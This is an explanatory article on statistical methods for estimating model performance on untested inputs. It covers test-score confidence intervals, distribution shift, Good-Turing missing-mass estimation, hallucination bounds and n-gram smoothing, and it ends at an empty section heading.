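# Estimating model performance on inputs a model has never been tested on

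## What a test result says about inputs outside the test

Developers measure an AI model by giving it a set of tasks and counting how often it succeeds. The set is always small compared with the number of inputs the model handles in use. GPQA-Diamond, a common test of graduate-level science, has 198 questions, while a popular chatbot answers many millions of requests a day. Anyone who relies on the score is extrapolating from tested inputs to untested ones. The methods for doing this, some of them much older than modern AI, differ mostly in what they assume about the untested inputs.

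An *input* is everything the model receives for one response, including the question, any standing instructions, the earlier conversation and the output of tools such as a search engine. An *input distribution* describes how often each kind of input occurs in a given setting. A coding assistant at a bank and a homework helper have different input distributions, even if some requests turn up in both. The *support* of a distribution is the set of inputs with a non-zero chance of occurring under it. A request that includes forty-year-old banking code is in the support of the bank assistant's distribution but probably not the homework helper's.

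*Expected performance* is the average score under a distribution, counting each kind of input as often as it occurs. If kind 1 makes up a share p₁ of the inputs and the model gets a fraction a₁ of them right, and so on for the other kinds, then

A = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + p₃a₃ + …

The same model's expected performance can differ from one setting to another because the share of each kind of input depends on the setting, even though the model's accuracy on each kind stays the same.

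An input is *in-distribution* if it comes from the same distribution as some reference set, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it comes from a different one. The label therefore depends on the choice of reference set. Developers train a language model in several stages on different data, so an input can be in-distribution for one stage and OOD for another, as *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) points out. It is also hard to be sure that anything is absent from web-scale training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on machine-written stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, and then adding some. The natural reference set for judging a test score is the test itself.

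How well a test score predicts performance on a new input depends on where that input comes from. The input may be a new draw from the tested distribution, or it may come from a setting with the same kinds of input in different proportions. It may also be of a kind that the test lacked, or trigger a failure so rare that the sample missed it. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI agents, between cases like the held-out ones, cases from other domains, and cases that users have reworded adversarially. It argues that a leaderboard average does not directly predict performance on any of these. That claim is too strong for cases like the held-out ones, as long as the test was a fair sample.

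### A new draw from the tested distribution

A *held-out test set* is a set of labelled examples that developers keep out of training and use to measure performance. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) calls splitting the data this way the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. The split is necessary because training fits the model to its training examples, so its error rate on them is a biased estimate of its error rate on other examples. The *Generalization* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* explains that with fresh examples, the task is just to estimate a mean.

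Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 held-out items correctly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats such items as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the standard error of a score s on n items is

SE = √(s(1 − s)/n)

For a model that scores 90% on 1,000 random items, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or 0.95 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so the result is 90% ± 1.9 points. If someone repeated the test many times with new random items, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's expected performance.

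The formula for the interval doesn't include the size of the population. A thousand random items measure the average about as well for a trillion possible inputs as for a million, because random selection picks each kind of input roughly as often as it occurs, including kinds that nobody thought to label. The interval applies only to the average, though, and gives no assurance about any single input.

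In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) list three conditions that together justify inferring a model's expected performance from its test score: the test data are independent of the model, the items are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough items. We can calculate whether there are enough items, but the other two conditions often fail.

Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data, means that the test is no longer independent of the model. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites contamination as the company's reason for abandoning that test, which it published in August 2024 and which requires models to resolve 500 real issues in public Python software. One remedy is to keep the test data secret. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards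 and Technology (NIST) launched a testing programme with data that model developers cannot access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

When test items come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, a model tends to get the items in a group right or wrong together. They therefore carry less information than the same number of independent items. Miller's correction adds the correlations within each group to the variance. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, it raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. If the 1,000 items above came from 200 passages with five questions each, and the model always got all five right or all five wrong, the interval would widen from ±1.9 to ±4.2 points. Errors of this size matter for rankings. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed one public leaderboard and found that a third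 of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, test makers often gather whatever suitable material already exists. In that case, the larger population that the items are meant to represent, and that the interval assumes, is partly fictional. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) want evaluators at least to state what they are estimating. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the test, and its only uncertainty comes from randomness in the model's answers. Generalized accuracy is performance on the wider universe of similar questions, so it is the only one of the two that applies beyond the test, though only to questions of the same sort. Its intervals are wider because they also account for chance in the choice of questions.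 Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of that work.

### A changed mix of tested kinds

Now look inside the 1,000 items. Say 800 are easy and the model gets 98% of them right, while 200 are hard and it gets 58% right. The score is 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 58 = 90%, as before. A company then deploys the model in a setting where 40% of inputs are easy and 60% are hard. Expected accuracy there is

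0.4 × 98 + 0.6 × 58 = 74%

The model has not changed, but the new estimate of 74% is far outside the interval of 88.1% to 91.9% because that interval applies only to the tested mix. The new estimate is also less precise, at about ±4 points, because most of its weight comes from 200 items.

The correction requires the proportion of each kind of input in the new setting and the model's accuracy on each kind. It also assumes that the model is as accurate on each kind in the new setting as it was in the test. If the company's hard inputs are harder than the hard test items, 74% is too high, and the company can't detect the error from the test data. Importance weights extend the same idea from two kinds of input to individual inputs.

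Real inputs do shift. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) grouped real requests to OpenAI's models by month, type of user and place, then compared the groups using a similarity measure on which values nearer 0 mean a greater shift. The average was 0.54 for prompts from different periods and 0.05 for prompts from different places. They also fine-tuned small open models on one group's prompts and compared each with a copy of the same model fine-tuned on prompts from the group being tested. On average, the copy trained on the tested group did better in 73% of the comparisons.

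The 73% comes from comparisons in which an AI judge picked the winners. A model can lose to a better-matched rival without losing accuracy, so the figure can't be used in the formula above. "In-distribution" in the experiment also refers to the fine-tuning data, not to a test set. Some of the shift probably consisted of new kinds of request, which reweighting can't handle.

### A kind of input that the test lacked

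Suppose instead that 90% of use keeps the test's mix and the other 10% is of a kind that the test never contained, for instance questions in a language that none of the items used. Write q for this share and u for the model's unknown accuracy on it:

A = (1 − q) × 90% + q × u

Accuracy on the untested inputs, u, could be anything from 0 to 100%, so overall accuracy can lie anywhere from 81% to 91%. The width of that range equals the untested share of inputs, 10%. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) derives the same bound for surveys in which some outcomes are missing. Testing more inputs of the kinds already tested would hardly narrow the range. Sampling error adds about 1.7 points at each end, and a million test items would remove almost all of that but leave the other ten points.

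To report a single number, an evaluator has to assume something about u. Quoting 90% for the new setting assumes that the model does as well on the missing kind as on everything else. Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions make an inference less credible. A weaker assumption can still narrow the range. If the evaluator can defend the assumption that the missing kind is no easier than the hard items, u is at most 58% and the range narrows to between 81% and 86.8%.

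The research group Epoch AI has applied this reasoning to SWE-bench Verified. Sixteen of the test's 500 tasks do not run reliably on Epoch AI's machines, so it scores models on the other 484. In the worst case described in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a model solves every included task and none of the excluded ones, which makes its score 3.2 points (16/500) too high. Epoch AI expects a far smaller effect because models had already solved 11 of the 16 in other runs.

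Larger gaps in that test are harder to measure. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that the test's tasks come from 12 public Python projects, with nearly half from the web framework Django. Annotators judged that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the tasks in under an hour and that only three would take more than four hours. The test includes no private codebases or languages other than Python. No one knows what share of professional programming falls outside the test, so both q and u are unknown and the evaluator cannot calculate the range.

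### The set-up around the question

The input includes everything the model receives, so a change in the surrounding software can move every input outside the tested distribution. The untested share is then 100%, and the worst-case range for performance runs from 0 to 100%. The only way to find out how much performance changes is to measure it under several set-ups.

For AI agents, the most important part of the set-up is the scaffold, the software that operates the model, supplies its prompts and gives it tools. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching the scaffold while keeping the tasks the same changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight Chinese model. Sampling error on 500 tasks is about ±4 points at a score of 70%, so luck in the choice of tasks could not plausibly explain these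 gaps. Brand and Denain had seen one mechanism in their own runs: some models often failed to call the tools they were given, and each time this made them fail the task. These models date from 2025, and Epoch AI found that the scaffold had larger effects on weaker models, so today's gaps may be smaller. Still, when Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits together in February 2026 and retested key models, their scores rose significantly.

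Simple question-and-answer tests are less sensitive to prompts and sampling settings. Epoch AI varied both for one model on GPQA-Diamond and got average scores from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant. The test has 198 questions, so a single run scoring 77% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±5.9 points.

The computing resources available during a test can also affect the score. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line, under six different resource allocations. Under strict limits, a momentary spike in memory use can kill a run that would otherwise have succeeded, and the run is then scored as a failure by the model. In longer interactions, the model also shapes its own later inputs, because its earlier replies and the results of its actions come back to it. Two models working on the same task may therefore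 soon receive different inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists this dependence of the data distribution on the model's own behaviour as an unsettled problem.

### A failure too rare to appear in the sample

An evaluator can match the mix of inputs, the kinds of input and the set-up to real use and still miss a rare failure. Suppose the model from the running example deletes a user's files by mistake on one input in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of containing no such case (0.9999^1,000). At a million requests a day, the model would delete files by mistake about 100 times a day.

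The usual standard error is uninformative here. With no deletions in 1,000 items, s is 100% and the formula gives √(1 × 0/1,000) = 0, so the confidence interval has no width. The rule of three is more useful. If n random trials produce zero failures, a true failure rate of up to about 3/n is still plausible at 95% confidence. In this example that is 0.3%, or 3,000 deletions a day. These failures lie within the support of the tested distribution, so more sampling would eventually find them, unlike failures on a kind of input that the test lacked. The evaluator would need about 30,000 items to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

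## Estimating how much has never been seen, from the 1940s

The rule of three gives an upper bound on how often one particular failure occurs when a sample contains no case of it. Statisticians can also estimate the *missing mass*, the probability that the next observation belongs to any kind absent from the sample, without knowing what those kinds are. The method dates from the 1940s and depends on counting the kinds that appeared exactly once.

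### Butterflies and a codebook

In the early 1940s the naturalist Steven Corbet returned to England after two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya. His collection held 620 species, of which he had caught 118 once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. According to *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015), Corbet asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species he would find in another two years. The answer depends on the species he had not yet caught, which were missing from his table.

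Fisher, Corbet and Williams (1943), in *The Relation Between the Number of Species and the Number of Individuals*, assumed a curve for how many species are caught once, twice, three times and so on. If n₁ species are caught once, the curve predicts that n₁x/2 are caught twice and n₁x²/3 three times, with x just under 1. For Corbet's Malayan butterflies, it gave 135 species caught once, against the 118 he found, and the overall fit was good. But nobody could check whether the curve also described the species he had not caught.

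Alan Turing met a similar problem at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, as *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* (McAllester and Schapire, 2000) describes. To set part of the key for the German navy's Enigma cipher machine, the operator picked a three-letter sequence from a book that listed all such sequences in random order. Operators tended to pick entries that someone had used before, such as the one at the top of a page where the binding was creased. Turing wanted to use a sample of previously used entries to estimate the chance that the current entry was a repeat.

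I. J. Good, Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, published the solution with Turing's permission. *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (Good, 1953) credits Turing with the central formula but does not mention codes. Good disclosed his wartime work only in 1976, according to *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023).

### Leaving out one observation

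The formula follows from a short argument. Take a sample of N observations, set one aside at random and treat it as the next one to arrive. Its kind is new to the other N − 1 observations exactly when that kind occurs once in the full sample. If N₁ kinds occur once, the chance of this is N₁/N, so

missing mass ≈ N₁/N

The argument is exact, on average, for a sample of N − 1 observations. The full sample has one more observation, so it misses slightly less, but McAllester and Schapire prove that the average difference is at most 1/N.

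The same step gives better probabilities for the kinds that did occur. The observation set aside belongs to a kind seen r times among the others exactly when that kind occurs r + 1 times in the full sample. There are (r + 1)Nᵣ₊₁ such observations, where Nᵣ₊₁ is the number of kinds that occur r + 1 times. All the kinds seen r times therefore have a combined probability of about (r + 1)Nᵣ₊₁/N. Dividing this among the Nᵣ kinds gives each a probability of r*/N, where the adjusted count is

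r* = (r + 1)Nᵣ₊₁/Nᵣ

If a developer sorts 1,000 user requests into kinds and finds 120 kinds that occur once and 50 that occur twice, the next request has about a 120/1,000, or 12%, chance of being a new kind. Each kind seen once gets an adjusted count of 2 × 50/120, or about 0.83, so its estimated probability is 0.083% instead of 0.1%. Together, the 120 kinds get 10% of the probability instead of 12%, and the 2 percentage points removed go toward the 12% for unseen kinds. Moving probability from seen to unseen events is called *smoothing*, and Katz back-off later applied it to sequences of words.

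Small or irregular values of Nᵣ can make the adjusted counts unreliable. In a collection of 15,609 moths that Good analysed, 11 species occurred twice and 15 occurred three times, so the formula turns a count of 2 into 3 × 15/11 = 4.1. The adjustment should normally lower a small count or leave it almost unchanged. When Good fitted smooth curves to the Nᵣ before applying the formula, he got values between 2.0 and 2.3, depending on the curve. The missing-mass estimate uses only N₁ from these counts, so this problem affects it less.

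The estimate of 12% has sampling error, since another 1,000 requests would contain a different number of kinds seen once. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the average squared error for N requests is at most about 0.62/N, whatever the distribution of requests. For 1,000 requests, that is a typical error of 2.5 percentage points or less.

McAllester and Schapire proved a guarantee in a different form. With probability at least 1 − δ,

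missing mass ≤ N₁/N + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/δ)/N)

At 95% confidence, the margin for 1,000 requests is 29 points, so the missing mass could be as high as 41%, which is too loose a bound to be very useful. With a million requests, the margin is below one point. The bound requires no assumption about how common the different kinds are.

### The number of new kinds in a larger sample

Corbet had asked for a number of species, and the missing mass does not give one. A missing mass of 12% could be a few hundred uncommon species or millions of extremely rare ones. In 1956 Good and G. H. Toulmin answered Corbet's kind of question without assuming a curve, in *The number of new species, and the increase in population coverage*.

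Consider a kind that occurs λ times on average in a sample of the original size. If its occurrences are independent, it is absent from the first sample with probability e^(−λ). It appears in a further sample, t times as large, with probability 1 − e^(−tλ). The chance that it is new in the further sample is the product of the two. Writing the second factor as a power series gives

e^(−λ) × (tλ − (tλ)²/2! + (tλ)³/3! − …)

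Now e^(−λ)λⁱ/i! is the chance that the kind occurs exactly i times in the first sample. Summing over all kinds therefore turns the terms into the expected numbers of kinds seen once, twice, three times and so on. Putting in the observed numbers gives the Good–Toulmin estimate of how many new kinds the further sample will contain:

U = tN₁ − t²N₂ + t³N₃ − …

For another two years in Malaya, t is 1 and the sum is 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75 new species. In the 1,000-request example, t is 0.1 for the next 100 requests, which should include about 0.1 × 120 − 0.01 × 50 = 11.5 new kinds.

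The formula fails when the further sample is larger than the first, because the powers of t then grow without limit. Corbet stopped collecting a species after 24 specimens, and he had three species with exactly 24. For four more years of trapping, t is 2 and the 24th term alone is −2²⁴ × 3, or about minus 50 million species.

Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted reduced the problem in their 1976 study of Shakespeare's vocabulary. They multiplied the i-th term by the probability of getting at least i heads in k tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/(1 + t). This factor shrinks the late terms and removes those beyond the k-th. Shakespeare's known works total 884,647 words and contain 31,534 different words, of which 14,376 occur once. The missing mass is 1.6%, yet Efron and Thisted estimated that a second body of work the same size would contain about 11,430 new words. For an unlimited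 amount of new writing, they could give only a lower bound of about 35,000 words beyond those he used.

Their method had no proof for t above 1 until Orlitsky and colleagues supplied one. Orlitsky and colleagues cut the series off at a random point and average over the possible cut-offs, so that errors in opposite directions largely cancel. Efron and Thisted's weights are a special case. With well-chosen weights, the mean squared error is at most about N^(−1/t), on a scale where 1 corresponds to an error of tN, the largest possible number of new kinds.

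For a fixed accuracy, t can grow only in proportion to the logarithm of N, so going from 1,000 observations to a million only doubles t. The same paper proves that no estimator can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Measuring error relative to tN is also lenient, because when a further sample contains few new kinds, an error that is small compared with tN can be larger than the number being estimated.

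### From the frequency of new kinds to performance

Suppose the developer writes test items for every kind of input found in the 1,000 requests, and the model scores 90% when each kind is weighted by how often it occurs. Its overall accuracy is then A = (1 − q) × 90% + q × u, where q is the missing mass, or the share of inputs whose kinds were not tested, and u is the model's accuracy on those inputs. Here q is about 12% and u is unknown, so overall accuracy could be anywhere from 79% to 91%.

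The model's accuracy on the new kinds, u, is still unknown, because the counts record which requests arrived, not how well the model handled them. Two models that receive the same requests have the same missing mass, even if one fails on every new kind of request and the other fails on none.

Estimating u requires grading some of the model's answers. The leave-one-out argument suggests that the 120 requests whose kind occurred once can stand in for requests of new kinds, as long as the developer has not used them to improve the model. A score on 120 requests has a 95% margin of error of up to ±9 percentage points.

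All these estimates assume that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. If every user sends each unusual request twice, almost no kind of request occurs exactly once, so the estimated missing mass is near zero even though each new user brings new kinds. One remedy is to treat each user as a single observation containing a set of kinds. Orlitsky and colleagues also cover this version of the problem.

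Change over time is harder to deal with. Fisher and colleagues warned that in temperate climates, results from one part of the year usually do not apply to other seasons. Seegmiller and Preum compared prompts from different months and found that user requests change too. A sample from this month can't measure how many new kinds of requests next month's events will create.

The analyst also has to decide what counts as one kind. Biologists largely agree on what a butterfly species is, but Good had to choose a rule for chess openings. He treated two openings as the same if their first six moves matched, a choice he called arbitrary. In 385 published games he found 174 openings, 126 of which appeared only once, so a player who learned all 174 would recognise the opening in about 67% of future games. Matching fewer moves would probably have raised that figure.

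User requests can be divided into kinds even more freely. The missing mass is close to 100% if any change of wording makes a new kind, since nearly every request is then unique, and it is zero if the only kinds are "coding" and "other". Kinds used to predict performance should group requests on which the model is about equally accurate, but we can't tell from the counts which requests those are.

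### Facts that a language model saw once

Later research on hallucination, in which a language model produces plausible but false statements, used the same estimate. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) study arbitrary facts, such as what a stranger ate for lunch last Tuesday, which do not follow from other facts by any rule. They assume that the training documents are independent draws without errors and that the model is calibrated, here meaning that the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements occur in real text.

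The Good–Turing argument implies that the share of facts in new text missing from the training data is about equal to the share of factual statements in the training data whose fact appears there only once. A calibrated model must give roughly that much probability to statements it has not seen. Nothing in the training data distinguishes the true ones from the plausible false ones, and far more of them are false, so almost all of this probability goes to false statements.

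Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that receive prompts and may answer "I don't know". In their example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model, one that has only learned to predict text, should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

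error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples N. E is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question (364 for birthdays), and δ measures miscalibration. The correction for sample size matters more than it appears to in the simple example. If s is 20% and calibration is perfect, the bound is 18% for 100 million training examples but only about 8% for one million.

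*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) found in controlled simulations that the hallucination rate rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared exactly once in the training data. Miao and Kearns then deliberately made models less calibrated by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, which halved the hallucination rate in some cases.

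A count of facts seen once can limit performance in this case only because the assumptions already put accuracy on unseen facts close to zero, and those assumptions do not hold for every model or every fact. Kalai and colleagues note that a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and reply "I don't know" to everything else, which would avoid hallucination but sacrifice calibration. Training after the base stage can also reduce calibration. Kalai and Vempala add that the argument gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic, or on facts that appear many times, such as the titles of most published articles. The share of facts seen once therefore does not predict a finished chatbot's error rate.

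### Estimating how many theorems a model knows

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, apply the species estimators to a model's own output. Their method, KnowSum, sends a model the same prompt many times, discards invalid answers and merges different names for the same item. It then counts how often each item occurs and applies Efron and Thisted's version of the series. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times for a list of 20 theorems, and checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 868 different theorems and its newer GPT-4o produced 702, but the estimated total was higher for GPT-4o (1,189) than for GPT-3.5 Turbo (1,064).

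According to the paper, models typically express only 20–50% of their estimated knowledge. The theorem test does not fit that summary, because seven of the nine models had produced more than half of their estimated total.

The totals also depend on extrapolating to 100 times as many answers as the models gave. Li and colleagues hid some of the answers and accurately predicted how many new theorems they contained, but tested this only up to three times the observed sample. For 600,000 requested names and a t of 100, Orlitsky and colleagues' error limit N^(−1/t) is about 0.88. Always guessing half the maximum would score 0.25 on the same scale, so the theory doesn't guarantee a useful estimate that far beyond the sample.

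Li and colleagues chose a t of 100 because the estimates level off at around 80. The formula alone causes this, since its weights approach fixed values as t grows and k stays the same. The 20 names in a list are also not independent draws, because models tend to avoid repeating themselves within a list.

The estimated total was 201 theorems for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models of early 2025, and 1,331 for an open model from Meta with only 3 billion parameters. It is more likely that Claude kept giving the same famous theorems in response to the same prompt than that the smaller model knew over six times as much mathematics. Li and colleagues found that clearer instructions and more random sampling raised the totals, and they acknowledge that knowing a theorem's name is not the same as understanding it.

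## Giving probabilities to word sequences never seen, from 1957

In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky used two sentences to argue that statistics could not explain grammar. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is meaningless but grammatical, while the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", are ungrammatical. Chomsky assumed that neither sentence, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English. A statistical model would then reject both for the same reason and could not distinguish them.

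Pereira (2000) points out in *Formal grammar and information theory* that Chomsky's argument works only if a statistical model has to give probability zero to anything it has not seen. Good had published a way around this four years before Chomsky wrote. However, his method, the Good–Turing estimate, gives only the combined probability of all unseen cases, and comparing two unseen sentences requires a separate probability for each. From about 1980, speech recognition researchers worked out how to divide the total using data from broader, related cases. An evaluator faces a similar task when a kind of input has few test items or none.

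### Short contexts and missing triples

A language model gives a probability to any sequence of words. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given all the words before it. Most long strings of preceding words are new, so nobody can count what usually follows them. An *n-gram model* therefore looks only at the last n − 1 words. A bigram model (n = 2) uses one preceding word and a trigram model (n = 3) uses two. The simplest bigram estimate is a relative frequency:

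p(w | v) = c(vw)/c(v)

Here c(v) is the number of times the word v occurs in the training text, and c(vw) is the number of times the word w comes immediately after v.

Researchers usually judge such a model by its *perplexity* on new text. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the W words that actually occur, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_W)^(−1/W)

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 58 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 58 equally likely words. Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* reports a perplexity of about 58 for a trigram model on *Wall Street Journal* sentences using a vocabulary of 5,000 common words, compared with about 110 for a bigram model and 742 for a model that used only the overall frequency of each word.

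Longer contexts help, but they need far more data. Manning and Schütze (1999) calculate in *Foundations of Statistical Natural Language Processing* that, with a vocabulary of 20,000 words, a bigram model has about 400 million probabilities to estimate and a trigram model has 8 trillion. They also cite a 1983 IBM experiment on a collection of laser patents, in which 23% of the word triples in further text from the collection had not appeared in the 1.5 million words of training text.

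Patents about one technology probably repeat themselves more than most writing. *Two Decades of Statistical Language Modeling* (Rosenfeld, 2000) reports that a third of the word triples in newspaper articles were still new after training on 38 million words from the same source. More text reduces the problem but can't remove it. Manning and Schütze give the example of "comes across", which any number can follow, and no text contains every number.

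The relative frequency of every new triple is zero, and a single zero gives the whole sentence a probability of zero and makes the perplexity infinite. In speech recognition, the main use of these models at the time, the software looks for the most probable sentence given the sound. Chen and Goodman (1998) explain in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling* that it can never choose a sentence with probability zero, however clear the recording.

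### Adding one to every count

The oldest remedy, which goes back to Laplace in 1814, is to pretend that every possible pair occurred once more than it did. With V words in the vocabulary, the estimate becomes

p(w | v) = (c(vw) + 1)/(c(v) + V)

Chen and Goodman illustrate this with three training sentences: "John read Moby Dick", "Mary read a different book" and "She read a book by Cher". Relative frequencies give "John read a book" a probability of 0.06 and "Cher read a book" a probability of zero, because "read" never follows "Cher". Adding one to each count changes these probabilities to about 0.0001 and 0.00003, which are more sensible estimates.

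The method fails badly with a realistic vocabulary. *Enhanced Good-Turing and Cat.Cal*, the short version of a study that Church and Gale published in full in 1991, shows how badly. They split 44 million words of Associated Press newswire from 1988 into two halves by assigning alternate word pairs to each. They trained on one half and counted how often, on average, pairs with a given training count appeared in the other. The table compares those true averages with the Good–Turing estimates and with add-one estimates that Manning and Schütze calculated for the same text.

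| Occurrences in the training half | Average occurrences in the other half | Good–Turing estimate | Add-one estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000127 | 0.0000128 | 0.000137 |
| 1 | 0.448 | 0.446 | 0.000274 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 0.000411 |
| 5 | 4.22 | 4.19 | 0.000822 |

The newswire had a vocabulary of 400,653 words, which allows 160 billion pairs, and nearly all of them were missing from the training half. Add-one overestimates the frequency of each missing pair by a factor of about 11. Together, the missing pairs get more than 99.9% of the total probability, though they made up about 9% of the other half. The pairs that did occur share what is left, so a pair seen once gets about 1/1,600 of its true frequency. The Good–Turing estimates, which use only the training half, are within 1% of the true frequency in every row.

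Adding less than one to each count helps, but not enough. Manning and Schütze trained a bigram model on five Jane Austen novels, added a half to each count, and tested it on the clause "she was inferior to both sisters" from a sixth. The word "was" occurred 9,409 times in the training text, before 1,481 different words, but never before "inferior". Adding a half gave "inferior" a small probability but reduced that of "not", a common word after "was", from 0.065 to 0.036. The model gave the whole clause a probability about 570 times lower than a model that ignored context did.

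Gale and Sampson (1995), in *Good-Turing Frequency Estimation Without Tears*, tested such methods on 20 artificial texts of 100,000 words each, which they generated from word probabilities they had set themselves, so they knew the right answers. For words that occurred ten times or fewer, including those that never occurred, adding a half was typically off by a factor of 3, while a simple version of Good–Turing was off by about 15%. They expected larger errors on real text, where words are not independent draws.

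### Borrowing from shorter contexts

The basic Good–Turing method still gives every unseen pair the same probability. Suppose neither "burnish the" nor "burnish thou" occurs in the training text. Chen and Goodman argue that "burnish the" is more likely, because "the" is much more common than "thou".

Church and Gale used the same kind of information. They sorted pairs into about 35 groups by how common the two words were separately, and applied Good–Turing within each group. This gave them about 1,200 significantly different probabilities for unseen pairs, spread over five orders of magnitude. The estimates agreed well with the other half of the newswire.

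Frederick Jelinek and Robert Mercer had proposed a more general solution in 1980, which was to mix the estimate for the specific context with one that ignores it:

p(w | v) = λ × c(vw)/c(v) + (1 − λ) × p(w)

Here p(w) is the overall frequency of the word w, and the weight λ lies between 0 and 1. In the Austen example, "inferior" makes up 0.00005 of all words. If λ is 0.8, the probability of "inferior" after "was" is 0.2 × 0.00005 = 0.00001 instead of zero. The probability of "not" after "was" stays above 0.8 × 0.065 = 0.052, so it falls much less than when 0.5 was added to every count. For a trigram model, the same formula mixes the trigram estimate with the smoothed bigram estimate.

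The weight must be chosen using *held-out text*, which the modeller has not used for the counts. On the training text, the best weight is always 1, because relative frequencies fit that text best. On held-out text, the weight should be near 1 for a context that occurred thousands of times in training and low for one that occurred only once. There are too many contexts to set a weight for each, so Jelinek and Mercer grouped them and gave each group one weight. A later IBM paper suggested grouping contexts by how often they had occurred.

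In 1987 Slava Katz, also at IBM, published a method that consults the broader class only when the specific pair is missing, which is called *back-off*:

p(w | v) = d_r × c(vw)/c(v) if the pair occurred r times, with r above 0

p(w | v) = α(v) × p(w) if it never occurred

The discount d_r comes from the Good–Turing formula and is close to r*/r, the adjusted count divided by the real one. Katz did not discount counts above 5, because large counts are already reliable, so he had to discount the small counts slightly more. The unseen words share the freed probability in proportion to their overall frequency, and the factor α(v) scales their shares so that all the probabilities after v sum to 1.

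For example, Manning and Schütze describe a text in which "comes across" occurs ten times, followed by "as" eight times and by "more" and "a" once each. The count of 8 stays the same. With the counts from Church and Gale's newswire, d₁ is about 0.35, so the counts for "more" and "a" each fall from 1 to about 0.35. This leaves about 1.3 of the ten occurrences, or 13% of the probability, for every other word that could follow. A trigram model divides this share according to how often each word follows "across", regardless of the word before it.

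### Counting the contexts a word follows

A word's overall frequency can be a poor guide to how likely it is in a new context. In American newspapers, "Francisco" is common but almost always follows "San". After a word with little data, such as "burnish", the methods above would give "Francisco" a fairly high probability because it is common. That estimate is too high, because the count for "San Francisco" already accounts for nearly all of the word's occurrences.

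Reinhard Kneser and Hermann Ney solved this in 1995 by replacing a word's frequency with the number of different words it follows. In the version that Chen and Goodman tested, the bigram formula is

p(w | v) = max(c(vw) − D, 0)/c(v) + (D × N(v·)/c(v)) × N(·w)/N(··)

The first term subtracts a fixed discount D, between 0 and 1, from the count of every pair that occurred. N(v·) is the number of different words that follow v, so the bracket is the share of probability that the discounts free. The last fraction divides up that share. N(·w) is the number of different words that w follows, and N(··) is the number of different pairs in the text.

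Suppose "Francisco" and "glass" each occur 500 times, but "Francisco" follows only "San" while "glass" follows 200 different words. An estimate based on frequency makes them equally likely to appear after a word that neither has followed before. Kneser and Ney instead count how many different words each one follows, which makes "glass" 200 times more likely.

Chen and Goodman give an intuitive reason for counting this way. As one reads the training text in order, a word w sometimes appears after another word for the first time. A model built from the text so far would have no count for that pair and would have to rely on the broader class. N(·w) is the number of times this happens for w. The method therefore uses what happened when earlier contexts were new to predict what happens in new contexts, and it leaves out the many repeat occurrences, which provide little information about new contexts.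 The leave-one-out argument behind Good–Turing works in a similar way.

### Which method predicted new text best

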